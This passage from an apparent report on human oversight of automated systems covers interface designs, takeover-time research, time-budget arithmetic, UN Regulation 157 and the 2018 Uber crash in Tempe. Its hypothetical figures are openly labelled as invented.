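The confidence labels influenced people, which may be why the labels did not help. Participants rejected 74% of the Recommender's wrong advice when it was labelled somewhat confident and 64% when it was labelled highly confident. The researchers assigned the labels at random within the correct and the incorrect advice, so differences in mission difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap. An uncertainty display can direct attention to doubtful cases, but it makes confident errors harder to catch, and the example car is most dangerous when its policy is wrongly confident that the road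 is clear.

Other designs make the operator choose among several options instead of approving a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions, a tool that shows grid operators several ways to relieve an overloaded line, with the evidence for and against each. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people playing a game in which they tried to contain a wildfire made better decisions when an AI system narrowed the actions they could choose from. In a safety-critical system, this approach risks removing the right action from the list, which would prevent the operator from choosing it.

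*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of support for 32 professional pilots who had to consider diverting to another airport. One recommended an airport, and the other supported the pilots continuously as they worked towards a decision. The pilots decided faster when they had both, though speed is useful only if the decisions are also good. Continuous support also helped them think beyond the limits of the system, which an overseer needs to do when the system is wrong.

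A display can also help by giving people a reason to wait. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators monitored several automated vehicles on a screen that showed how likely each one was to need help. A timer started when a vehicle stopped, and a visual alert appeared after 10 seconds. Operators made unnecessary interventions less often when they had the alert than when the researchers removed it. Perhaps they learned that a vehicle stopped for a few seconds was usually just waiting in traffic. An evaluator would also need to know whether the alert delayed any necessary interventions.

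### What AI4REALNET has tested

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. It began in October 2023, is due to end in March 2027 and has a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include grid and railway companies, so it could produce evidence that student experiments cannot.

Its clearest result with operators so far comes from the Dutch control room of the grid company TenneT. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. GridOptions searches for solutions by optimisation rather than with a learned policy. An operator first looks at what will happen over the coming day if nobody acts, finds the overloaded lines, and then adds the tool's proposed strategies to a table to compare them.

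Eight operators each worked through 11 small tasks. All eight finished, four without help, and the average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69. Three operators then did broader tasks and rated the tool's workload at 0 and its usability at 92 out of 100. The researchers had chosen two of these three because they did very well in the first round.

This is good evidence that experienced operators can use the tool, but it is not evidence about oversight, because the tool never gave them a poor solution. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether operators can detect and deal with a poor solution. They add that a more stressful situation might produce different results. The study also did not compare these operators with others working without the tool.

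Most of the project's other work on operators is still at the design stage.

- **Grids.** Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators thinking aloud in two sessions. As the moment of action approaches, forecasts become more certain but time runs short. They therefore propose an interface that offers a single quick plan in real time, a set of staggered plans for later in the day, and a comparison of different forecasts for the next day.
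- **Railways.** Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, would replace one large AI system with many small ones that a traffic controller can understand and direct. One might list the trains affected by a blocked track, while the controller keeps the choice of rerouting strategy. They state that they have not yet built or tested this.
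- **Air traffic.** Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a planned system that would predict when to split or merge sectors of airspace, a decision that supervisors now make without an integrated tool.

The project has also prepared for larger trials. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but no results from trials with operators. It also describes software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, which could supply the faulty situations missing from the GridOptions test. As of February 2026, the project planned to integrate its grid software in April 2026 and issue the last release in March 2027 (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*).

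### A minimal design

A basic test of an explanation needs only two comparisons. Evaluators run each scenario with and without the explanation, and with the system deciding correctly and incorrectly. For the example car, the obstacle might be a parked lorry. The policy brakes in time in one version and continues at 100 km/h in the other. In each version, some drivers have an ordinary dashboard, while others also see which objects the car has detected.

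The two scores that matter are how often drivers intervene when the policy is wrong and how often they intervene when it is right. An intervention when the policy is wrong counts only if it comes early enough to prevent the crash. The invented results below are for two explanations, each tested in 40 cases where the policy was wrong and 40 where it was right.

| Display | Necessary interventions made | Unnecessary interventions | Correct responses overall |
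|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dashboard | 28 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 58 of 80 |
| Explanation A | 34 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 64 of 80 |
| Explanation B | 22 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 58 of 80 |

Explanation A helps drivers catch more errors. Explanation B makes them intervene less in general, and they miss six more real errors than with the dashboard. This difference isn't visible in the overall score, which is the same for Explanation B and the dashboard. Drivers might prefer Explanation B because it interrupts them less. A real trial would need more cases, since a difference between 28 and 34 out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

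*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a similar design for emergency medicine. Each of its 35 participants assessed 12 simulated patients: three without AI support, three with information the system had gathered, and six with both information and recommendations. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. The researchers had to include enough wrong ones to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would distrust the system. This is harder to do with a driving policy that is rarely wrong on the road.

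The scenarios should also include several kinds of wrong decision. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) had people judge a system that was perfect, one that missed people near the track, and one that also raised false alarms. Its subtitle, "Not all misses are alike", is a warning against testing an explanation on only one type of error. For the example car, an object missing from the display and an object shown in the wrong lane are different tests.

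Scripting the system's errors makes them easy to control, but people may respond differently to a real system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it examined only simulated the AI. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* points out that most experiments on transparency involve a single decision from fixed evidence. A driver has to notice a problem as it develops, so the example car should drive normally for some time before the lorry appears, and nobody should tell the driver that a decision is due.

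## Working out how much time the operator has

A driver can be alert, well informed and willing to act, and still have too little time. Evaluators can check for this before they run a trial. They compare the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention still prevents harm, with everything that has to happen within it. Oversight is possible only if

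time budget > monitor delay + transmission + noticing + understanding + acting + machine response.

The monitor delay is the time the monitor needs to raise the alarm. Transmission is the time that pictures and commands spend on a network, which is practically zero for a driver in the car. The machine response is the lag between pressing the pedal and full braking. For a stationary obstacle first detectable at distance *d*, the time budget is

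*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*b*),

where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking limit.

### The sum for the example car

Suppose neither the learned policy nor the safety filter has recognised the obstacle, so the car holds its speed of 100 km/h. Braking takes 64 of the 150 metres, so the time budget is the 3.1 seconds calculated earlier. A separate monitor with its own radar needs 0.5 seconds to confirm that the object is real, which leaves 2.6 seconds. If the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the driver has 2.4 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and press the pedal. A driver who is watching the road can start half a second earlier, but one looking at a phone has to wait for the alarm.

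The table repeats the calculation at other speeds and for a remote operator. The remote case uses an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds for the picture to reach the operator and another 0.3 seconds for the command to come back, although delays in real fleets vary.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time budget | Left for the driver | Left for a remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 109 m | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | none |
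| 100 km/h | 64 m | 3.1 s | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 41 m | 4.9 s | 4.2 s | 3.6 s |
| 60 km/h | 23 m | 7.6 s | 6.9 s | 6.3 s |

Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h nearly triples the driver's time, because the car approaches more slowly and needs less road to stop. If rain limits braking to 4 m/s², the driver at 100 km/h has 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4, a bigger loss than the remote link causes. A manufacturer that allows its car to drive in the rain should therefore calculate the driver's time for a wet road.

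### Why the average driver is the wrong one to plan for

Comparing the 2.4 seconds with an average reaction time can mislead, because the times drivers need to take over from automation are typically right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take far longer than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on such takeovers, warns against this kind of comparison.

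The following groups of drivers are invented. Their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

| Drivers | Mean time | Standard deviation | Too late with 2.4 s | Time needed for 99 in 100 to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | 10% | 2.8 s |
| Varied | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 27% | 5.4 s |
| Faster on average, more varied | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 22% | 6.1 s |

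All three groups have an average below 2.4 seconds, so a test based on averages would pass them all. The third group has the lowest average, but its drivers are too late more than twice as often as the consistent drivers.

The share of drivers who are too late is

1 − Φ((ln *T* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where *T* is the time available, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the drivers' times, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For the varied group, *μ* is 0.582 and *σ* is 0.472. With *T* = 2.4, the expression in brackets is 0.62 and Φ is 0.73, so 27% are too late. With the 1.8 seconds left for a remote operator, about half would be too late. At 60 km/h, with 6.9 seconds, only about 2 drivers in 1,000 would be.

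An evaluator should time each driver over the whole interval from the alarm to pressing the pedal. Adding up the average times for noticing, understanding and acting doesn't show how long slow drivers take. Adding up the slowest times for each stage can overestimate it, unless the same drivers are slow at every stage, as someone absorbed in a film might be.

Lateness is also a matter of degree. If full braking starts half a second too late, the example car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h instead of 100. Trials should therefore record whether the car stopped in time, how late each driver braked, and the speed of any impact.

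### The warning times that rules assume

Published time budgets can overstate how long the driver has to respond. Liang and colleagues count the time until the car, at its present speed, would reach the limit of what its automation can handle. When that limit is an obstacle and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the driver must start braking at least 2.3 seconds before that point. The commonly tested 7 seconds would therefore be a budget of 4.7 seconds as defined here. The studies in the review recommend from 5 to 15 seconds.

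Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found a 7-second warning suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. They propose adapting the warning time to the situation by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they analysed, the buffer averaged 6 seconds. But this can't give the example car's driver more time if the obstacle only becomes detectable at 150 metres.

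*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule on handing control back to a driver. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do other things until the car issues a transition demand, which is its request that the driver take over. The demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and its timing depends on why the car issued it.

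- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the event.
- For a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, the demand must follow immediately on detection.

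The car keeps driving during the demand and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in those 10 seconds and another 96 metres while stopping. It would therefore have to alert the driver about 370 metres before a motorway exit, or 13 seconds at that speed. That is ample time, but the car can give it only for events known in advance.

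In an unplanned event, the car waits 10 seconds for the driver to answer, but the driver is not guaranteed 10 seconds of warning before a hazard. The regulation requires a car approved for 100 km/h to detect objects at least 90 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², the rate on which the requirement is based, takes 77 metres. That leaves 13 metres, or about half a second, before the car must brake. At 130 km/h, the required range is 150 metres, which also leaves about half a second.

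No driver could be expected to read an alarm and brake in that time. The regulation instead requires the system itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when gentler braking would not prevent a collision. A manufacturer cannot cite the 10-second rule as evidence that the driver has 10 seconds to deal with an obstacle.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. In principle, a driver who stopped paying attention 20 seconds ago could still count as available, so a trial should include such drivers.

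These times come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, and none of their summaries mentions a change to the transition times. A fifth supplement, proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 185, a new and broader UN regulation on automated driving. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

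The new UN rules on automated driving will require manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence, instead of passing fixed tests (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A car that relies on a person to take over must first verify that the person is ready, and must reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*). The manufacturer of such a car would seem to need its own time-budget calculation to support its safety case.

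### The warning times that two cars gave

The 2025 tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* show how little warning a driver may get. The researchers tested two cars with driver assistance on a closed track, using experienced drivers who knew the procedure. They ran each scenario three times and averaged the results. Neither car issued a takeover request, so the researchers treated the cars' ordinary warnings as takeover requests.

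Car A drifted out of its lane on curves in three scenarios. The lane-departure warning came 0.79 seconds beforehand at 90 km/h, and 0.42 and 0.48 seconds beforehand at 120 km/h. The average across the three was 0.56 seconds. Car B left its lane on a curve in one scenario, and its warning came 0.47 seconds beforehand. Both cars also switched off their lane-keeping functions as soon as they gave the warning, when the driver most needed help steering.

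The researchers also put each car through eight scenarios with stationary targets, giving 16 combinations of car and scenario. In nine of them the car gave no warning. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. In three combinations the car warned the driver and stopped by itself. In the other four it warned the driver but left the driver to prevent the collision. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the example car's braking limit of 6 m/s² and the assumption that the car was still at its test speed when the warning came.

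| Car and target | Speed | Time to collision at the warning | Time left before full braking must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, pedestrian beside the road | 60 km/h | 1.67 s | 0.3 s |
| A, pedestrian crossing | 60 km/h | 2.02 s | 0.6 s |
| A, pedestrian beside the road | 60 km/h | 2.33 s | 0.9 s |
| A, stopped vehicle and pedestrian | 100 km/h | 3.62 s | 1.3 s |

Even the longest of these warnings left only about half of the 2.4 seconds that the driver in the example has, though in that case Car A had at least begun to slow down.

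The 10-second rule does not apply to the two cars, so they did not break it. They had Level 2 systems, which support a driver who is supposed to supervise throughout. The UN rules for such systems, available on EUR-Lex, describe them as capable of only parts of the driving task. A late warning is therefore legally less serious than it would be in a car whose driver is allowed to look away. But when the warning is late, the driver has to notice the problem unaided and may fail to do so.

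In one of the crashes on which the researchers based their scenarios, a car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the car hit the guardrail. The driver reacted 0.75 seconds before the impact, which occurred at 87 km/h.

The researchers conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering. Neither figure is a reliable minimum. The braking figure adds 2.72 seconds, an average takeover time from earlier studies, to 1.40 seconds, which is how long before a collision the test drivers took over, on average, when the car had given no warning. Many drivers need longer than the average, and the 1.40 seconds partly reflect the instruction to wait until a collision was no more than 2 seconds away. The steering figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning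 that car B gave, which doesn't measure how much time a driver needs.

### What to do when there is too little time

Suppose the manufacturer wants 99 in 100 of the varied drivers to brake the example car in time. Those drivers need up to 5.4 seconds, and the monitor and brakes take another 0.7, so the time budget has to grow from 3.1 to 6.1 seconds.

Earlier detection can give the operator this extra time if the car recognises the obstacle at about 230 metres instead of 150. That requires better sensors or warnings from other vehicles and the roadside. Distant objects are also harder to identify, so the monitor may raise more false alarms. Longer-range sensors on the car do not help when a bend or crest hides the obstacle.

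Driving more slowly requires no new equipment. With detection at 150 metres, the car would have to drive at about 70 km/h, and a 100-kilometre journey would take 86 minutes instead of 60. A car much slower than the surrounding traffic also creates a risk, because other drivers have to brake or overtake.

The manufacturer could instead narrow the operating domain, for example to dry roads with long sight lines. Customers would then have fewer chances to use the system, and the car would more often reach the edge of its domain and have to hand over control. Many of these handovers are predictable and can come early, but even on a suitable road a lorry can lose its load just ahead.

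An automatic safe state removes the need for a fast human response, but it requires equipment that works when the policy has failed. Under the United Nations regulation, a lane-keeping car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so it also needs side and rear sensors. False alarms also do more harm if the car stops in a live lane.

Finally, the manufacturer can give the person slower decisions, such as whether the car should set out in heavy snow or how it should continue after an automatic stop. People can make these decisions well because they have minutes to think. But the driver is then no longer a safeguard against late braking, so the manufacturer has to show that the car is safe enough in those last seconds without the driver's help.

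## How quickly and how well drivers take over

The example car's driver has 2.4 seconds between the alarm and the last moment to brake. It is hard to tell from published takeover times whether that is enough, because they depend heavily on who was driving, what else the driver was doing and when the researchers started timing. They also don't show whether the driver then did the right thing.

### Two averages that measure different things

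The review by Liang and colleagues compares two large collections of takeover times. The first contains 520 cases from published studies, whose means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The second, from Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi's *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), contains 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The review calculates an overall average of 1.14 seconds for this second collection.

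The overall average of 1.14 mostly reflects the faster manufacturers. The four manufacturers' averages range from 0.83 to 3.10, so a simple average of them would be at least about 1.40. The overall figure must therefore give more weight to manufacturers with more cases, and the slowest manufacturer can have supplied no more than about 14% of the cases.

Takeover times from real roads and simulators don't show that people react faster on real roads, because the drivers' tasks and the urgency differ. A manufacturer's test driver is usually paid to watch the road and expects the system to fail, whereas many simulator participants are watching a video or talking on the phone when the takeover request comes. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-critical takeovers that took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who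 are in no danger can finish what they are doing first, which may explain the longest means among the 520 cases.

A reported takeover time depends as much on when the measurement starts and ends as on the driver. Suppose the obstacle comes into the example car's view at 0 seconds and the alarm sounds at 0.5. The driver's hands reach the wheel at 1.5 seconds, the driver presses the brake at 2.6, and the automation switches off at 2.7. Researchers could report any of the following figures for this one event.

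| Clock starts | Clock stops | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle comes into view | Driver brakes | 2.6 s |
| Alarm | Driver brakes | 2.1 s |
| Alarm | Hands on the wheel | 1.0 s |
| Automation switches off | Driver brakes | −0.1 s |

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which studies generally identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They reject the time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel as a measure because earlier studies found that it hardly changes between easy and difficult situations. A manufacturer that reports hands-on times could therefore make a difficult takeover look as quick as an easy one.

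### Traffic, other tasks, urgency and warnings

One experiment in the review, by Körber and others, shows the effects of traffic and a phone conversation separately. The takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would have reached the hazard at 120 km/h. These are the younger drivers' average takeover times.

| Traffic | No other task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.6 s | 2.8 s |
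| Medium | 3.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Heavy | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |

Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds, and the phone conversation added at most 0.4. A driver in heavy traffic has to check whether the next lane is free before choosing between braking and steering. Oncoming traffic may have a different effect. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports an earlier finding that heavy oncoming traffic made drivers look back at the road sooner when their mental workload was low.

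If these times follow the lognormal distribution used in the previous section, about half of the drivers without a phone would need more than the example car's 2.4 seconds in light traffic, and about 85% would in heavy traffic. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the drivers had more time available and people respond faster under pressure. In another experiment in the review, drivers took an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. An evaluator therefore can't apply reaction times from a relaxed test to an emergency, or the reverse. Tight time budgets also tend to make drivers overreact, according to the review.

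*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that complex non-driving tasks generally slow drivers' responses, particularly tasks that occupy the hands and memory. But a moderately engaging task can help a driver who is tired or has spent a long time passively watching the road. A manufacturer that tests only alert drivers with no other task may therefore miss the slowest responses, which could come from either busy or bored drivers.

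Warnings that use more than one sense tend to work better. In a study in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers on the phone took an average of 2.6 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 2.1 seconds when it came with a sound. Adding vibration brought no further improvement (2.2 seconds). Wu and colleagues found that other studies disagree about adding touch, with some favouring warnings that combine sight, sound and touch, and others favouring sight and sound alone.

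Practice also shortens takeover times, which can distort a trial's results. If each participant takes over nine times, the average describes drivers with recent practice, whereas an owner may not have taken over in an emergency for months. Evaluators should therefore report the first takeover separately, even though this gives only one result per person.

### Nine takeovers at TU Delft

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that varied both traffic density and mental workload. In a simulator, 57 drivers travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre. During automated driving, they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. In the harder versions, they watched a blue box move around and pressed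 a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier.

Each driver experienced all nine combinations. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene ahead, three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared. The driver then had to steer into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right lane.

The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. They removed 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults, and another 16 because participants had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched to manual driving. Removing these 16 makes sense in a study of reaction times, but an evaluator running a safety trial should count a forgotten button press as a failed takeover.

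In a second paper on the experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) examine how well the drivers took over. Nobody crashed, but as traffic increased, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less safe, less satisfied with their driving and more pressed for time. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe and less satisfied, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

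Liang, Kästle and their co-authors also compared how well situation awareness and spare capacity predicted each driver's response. They define spare capacity as the driver's ability to handle the task minus its demands. Adding situation awareness to a model based on the driver's background reduced by 9% the error in predicting when the driver would press the button, while adding spare capacity made no significant difference. For the first deliberate steering or braking, spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and situation awareness by 6%.

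Being alert therefore seems to help drivers look up and press a button, while when they take real control seems to depend more on whether they can cope with the situation. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover. A driver who had just struggled may have rated the task as more demanding for that reason.

### Giving slower drivers more time

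A car could adapt the time budget to its driver by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. Liang and colleagues propose a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. These are the typical buffers participants said they wanted.

At the boundary, the rule gives a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver whose predicted takeover time is 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds in total, but one whose predicted time is 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A manufacturer would need to smooth out this step.

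The researchers also found that drivers performed best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. Every driver had 7 seconds in total, so these were the drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were more skilled or had an easier scenario, and giving a slower driver the same buffer might not have the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to vary the total time.

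Participants never drove with an adaptive budget. The researchers compared the rule with the time budgets participants said they would have preferred, and found its average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. The comparison shows that drivers would like the extra time, but not that it would make them safer. The researchers say the approach is mainly for situations that are not time-critical.

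### A quick response can be the wrong one

A driver can react quickly and still make things worse. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes a test in which 40 people sat in a real BMW surrounded by screens and had to recover when the automation failed. According to the institute's summary, *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking. A third of those who did so later believed they had braked.

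If the lane to the left of the example car is occupied, accelerating and steering could turn an avoidable collision into a worse one. That response would still look like a successful takeover in a log that recorded only the time of the first input. The drivers' mistaken memories are also a reason to check the pedal data before accepting participants' accounts of what they did. Half the participants said they had not seen the visual warning on the central console, although all had received visual and audible warnings.

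### What 16,446 takeovers on real roads show

Wang and Zhou's study avoids many of the problems of simulators. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers from advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The systems in the dataset control speed and steering while the driver supervises. Each takeover has a 20-second clip that includes video of the road and data on the car's movements and the driver's inputs. The manufacturer's system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot, an add-on driving system, was driving in the rest.

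Most takeovers are not responses to danger, because drivers also switch off the assistance to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos and removed these cases, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. Sorting the clips required judgement, and when the team relabelled 325 of them without seeing the original labels, the two sets agreed in 79% of cases.

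In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and the order is partly due to the systems' design, since pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off. Still, the figure shows that many drivers had already decided to intervene when the log recorded the takeover. How long they took to notice the problem and decide can't be measured from the clips, which contain no takeover request to use as a starting point.

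The study also tracked time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Across all the events with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

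This does not mean that the drivers made things worse. If *s* is the gap and *c* is the closing speed, time to collision keeps falling until the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

*c*²/*s*.

Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 50 metres behind a lorry doing 70 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. At that distance, it rises only if the car decelerates at more than 1.4 m/s². If the driver takes over but the car needs another second to start slowing, the time to collision drops to 5 seconds. An evaluation that stops recording when the driver takes control would miss this period, which is often the most dangerous part of the event.

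### What the recordings leave out

A collection of takeover clips omits cases in which a driver should have intervened but did nothing. If 100 situations call for an intervention and drivers respond to 90, the collection contains only those 90, and researchers cannot use it to work out that drivers missed the other 10. Wang and Zhou also note that calculating how often takeovers occur would require continuous recordings of ordinary driving.

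The researchers compared takeovers with periods when the car closed on the vehicle ahead and the assistance stayed on. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted. This suggests that they were responding to the car's actual behaviour. But nobody judged whether drivers should have taken over in the periods when the assistance stayed on, so the comparison doesn't give a rate of missed interventions.

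The drivers are not a random sample either. The recordings come from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers who shared data from their openpilot-based equipment. People who install such equipment probably know more about driver assistance than most car owners. They may supervise it better, or trust it more and supervise it less. The dataset cannot show which, and its results may not apply to someone driving a rental car with an unfamiliar system.

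### Losing vigilance

In the TU Delft experiment, the takeover request came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, and participants knew that it would come. The owner of an automated car might drive for months without having to prevent a crash. During that time, trips end safely whether the driver watches the road or glances at a phone, so the driver has little reason to keep watching.

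A better driving policy can make this problem worse. Suppose a car needs 100 critical interventions per million kilometres and its driver misses 5% of them, which leaves 5 failures. An update reduces the need to 10 interventions, but the driver now almost never sees a problem, so pays less attention and misses 60% of them, which leaves 6 failures. These figures are invented, and a smaller loss of attention would still have left the car safer overall. But manufacturers should not assume that drivers will supervise an improved policy as well as they supervised the old one.

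On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system and one operator in the driver's seat. The table follows the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The entry at 1.2 seconds comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and the last entry comes from KQED.

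| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | The system detects Herzberg but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 s before | It identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely |
| About 1 s before | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 s before | The operator begins to steer |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Less than 1 s after | The operator brakes |

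The car had been travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). With the example car's brakes, it would have needed to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. If the operator could have seen Herzberg when the sensors detected her, the time budget was 3.9 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. By the time this operator looked up, even an instant response could not have stopped the car before impact.

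According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as covered by Fortune (2018), the system was not designed to alert the operator, and Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving to reduce erratic behaviour. Streetsblog California (2019), citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber had also cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one five months earlier. The operator was therefore the last safeguard and the only person who could notice that the system had failed.

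The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It described long periods of looking away as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency.

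Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He points out that the vehicle had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable. In his view, the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. The evidence does not fully settle the dispute. Looking at a phone throughout a 19-minute trip is different from slowly losing concentration while trying to watch the road, and one crash cannot show how many operators would have done the same. But a safety case does not need to settle who was to blame, because both accounts imply that Uber could not rely on an instruction to pay attention.

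### Driver monitoring and takeovers that helped

A camera can show whether the driver is looking at the road. The Uber vehicle had one facing the operator, and investigators later used its video to see where she had been looking. A system that analysed such video during the drive could have warned her or stopped the car well before Herzberg came into view. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency check whether companies testing automated vehicles had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of operators' engagement where relevant.

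The evidence on how well cameras predict a driver's response is mixed. Liang and colleagues call visual attention a consistently validated predictor of takeover time that is ready for use, but a table in their review rates the evidence only as "emerging" and lists poor lighting and blocked views as possible problems for the cameras. In the TU Delft experiment, drivers who glanced at the road more often before the takeover request looked back at it sooner, but drivers' ratings of their own capacity were more informative about takeover time than where they had looked. Cameras are therefore better at detecting that a driver is looking at a phone than at detecting whether a driver who is watching the road is ready to act.

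If the driver ignores the monitoring system's warning, the car has to slow down or stop, and a trial should test this with drivers who are actually distracted. The trial should also measure how often the system warns attentive drivers, because they may try to defeat it if it warns them too often.

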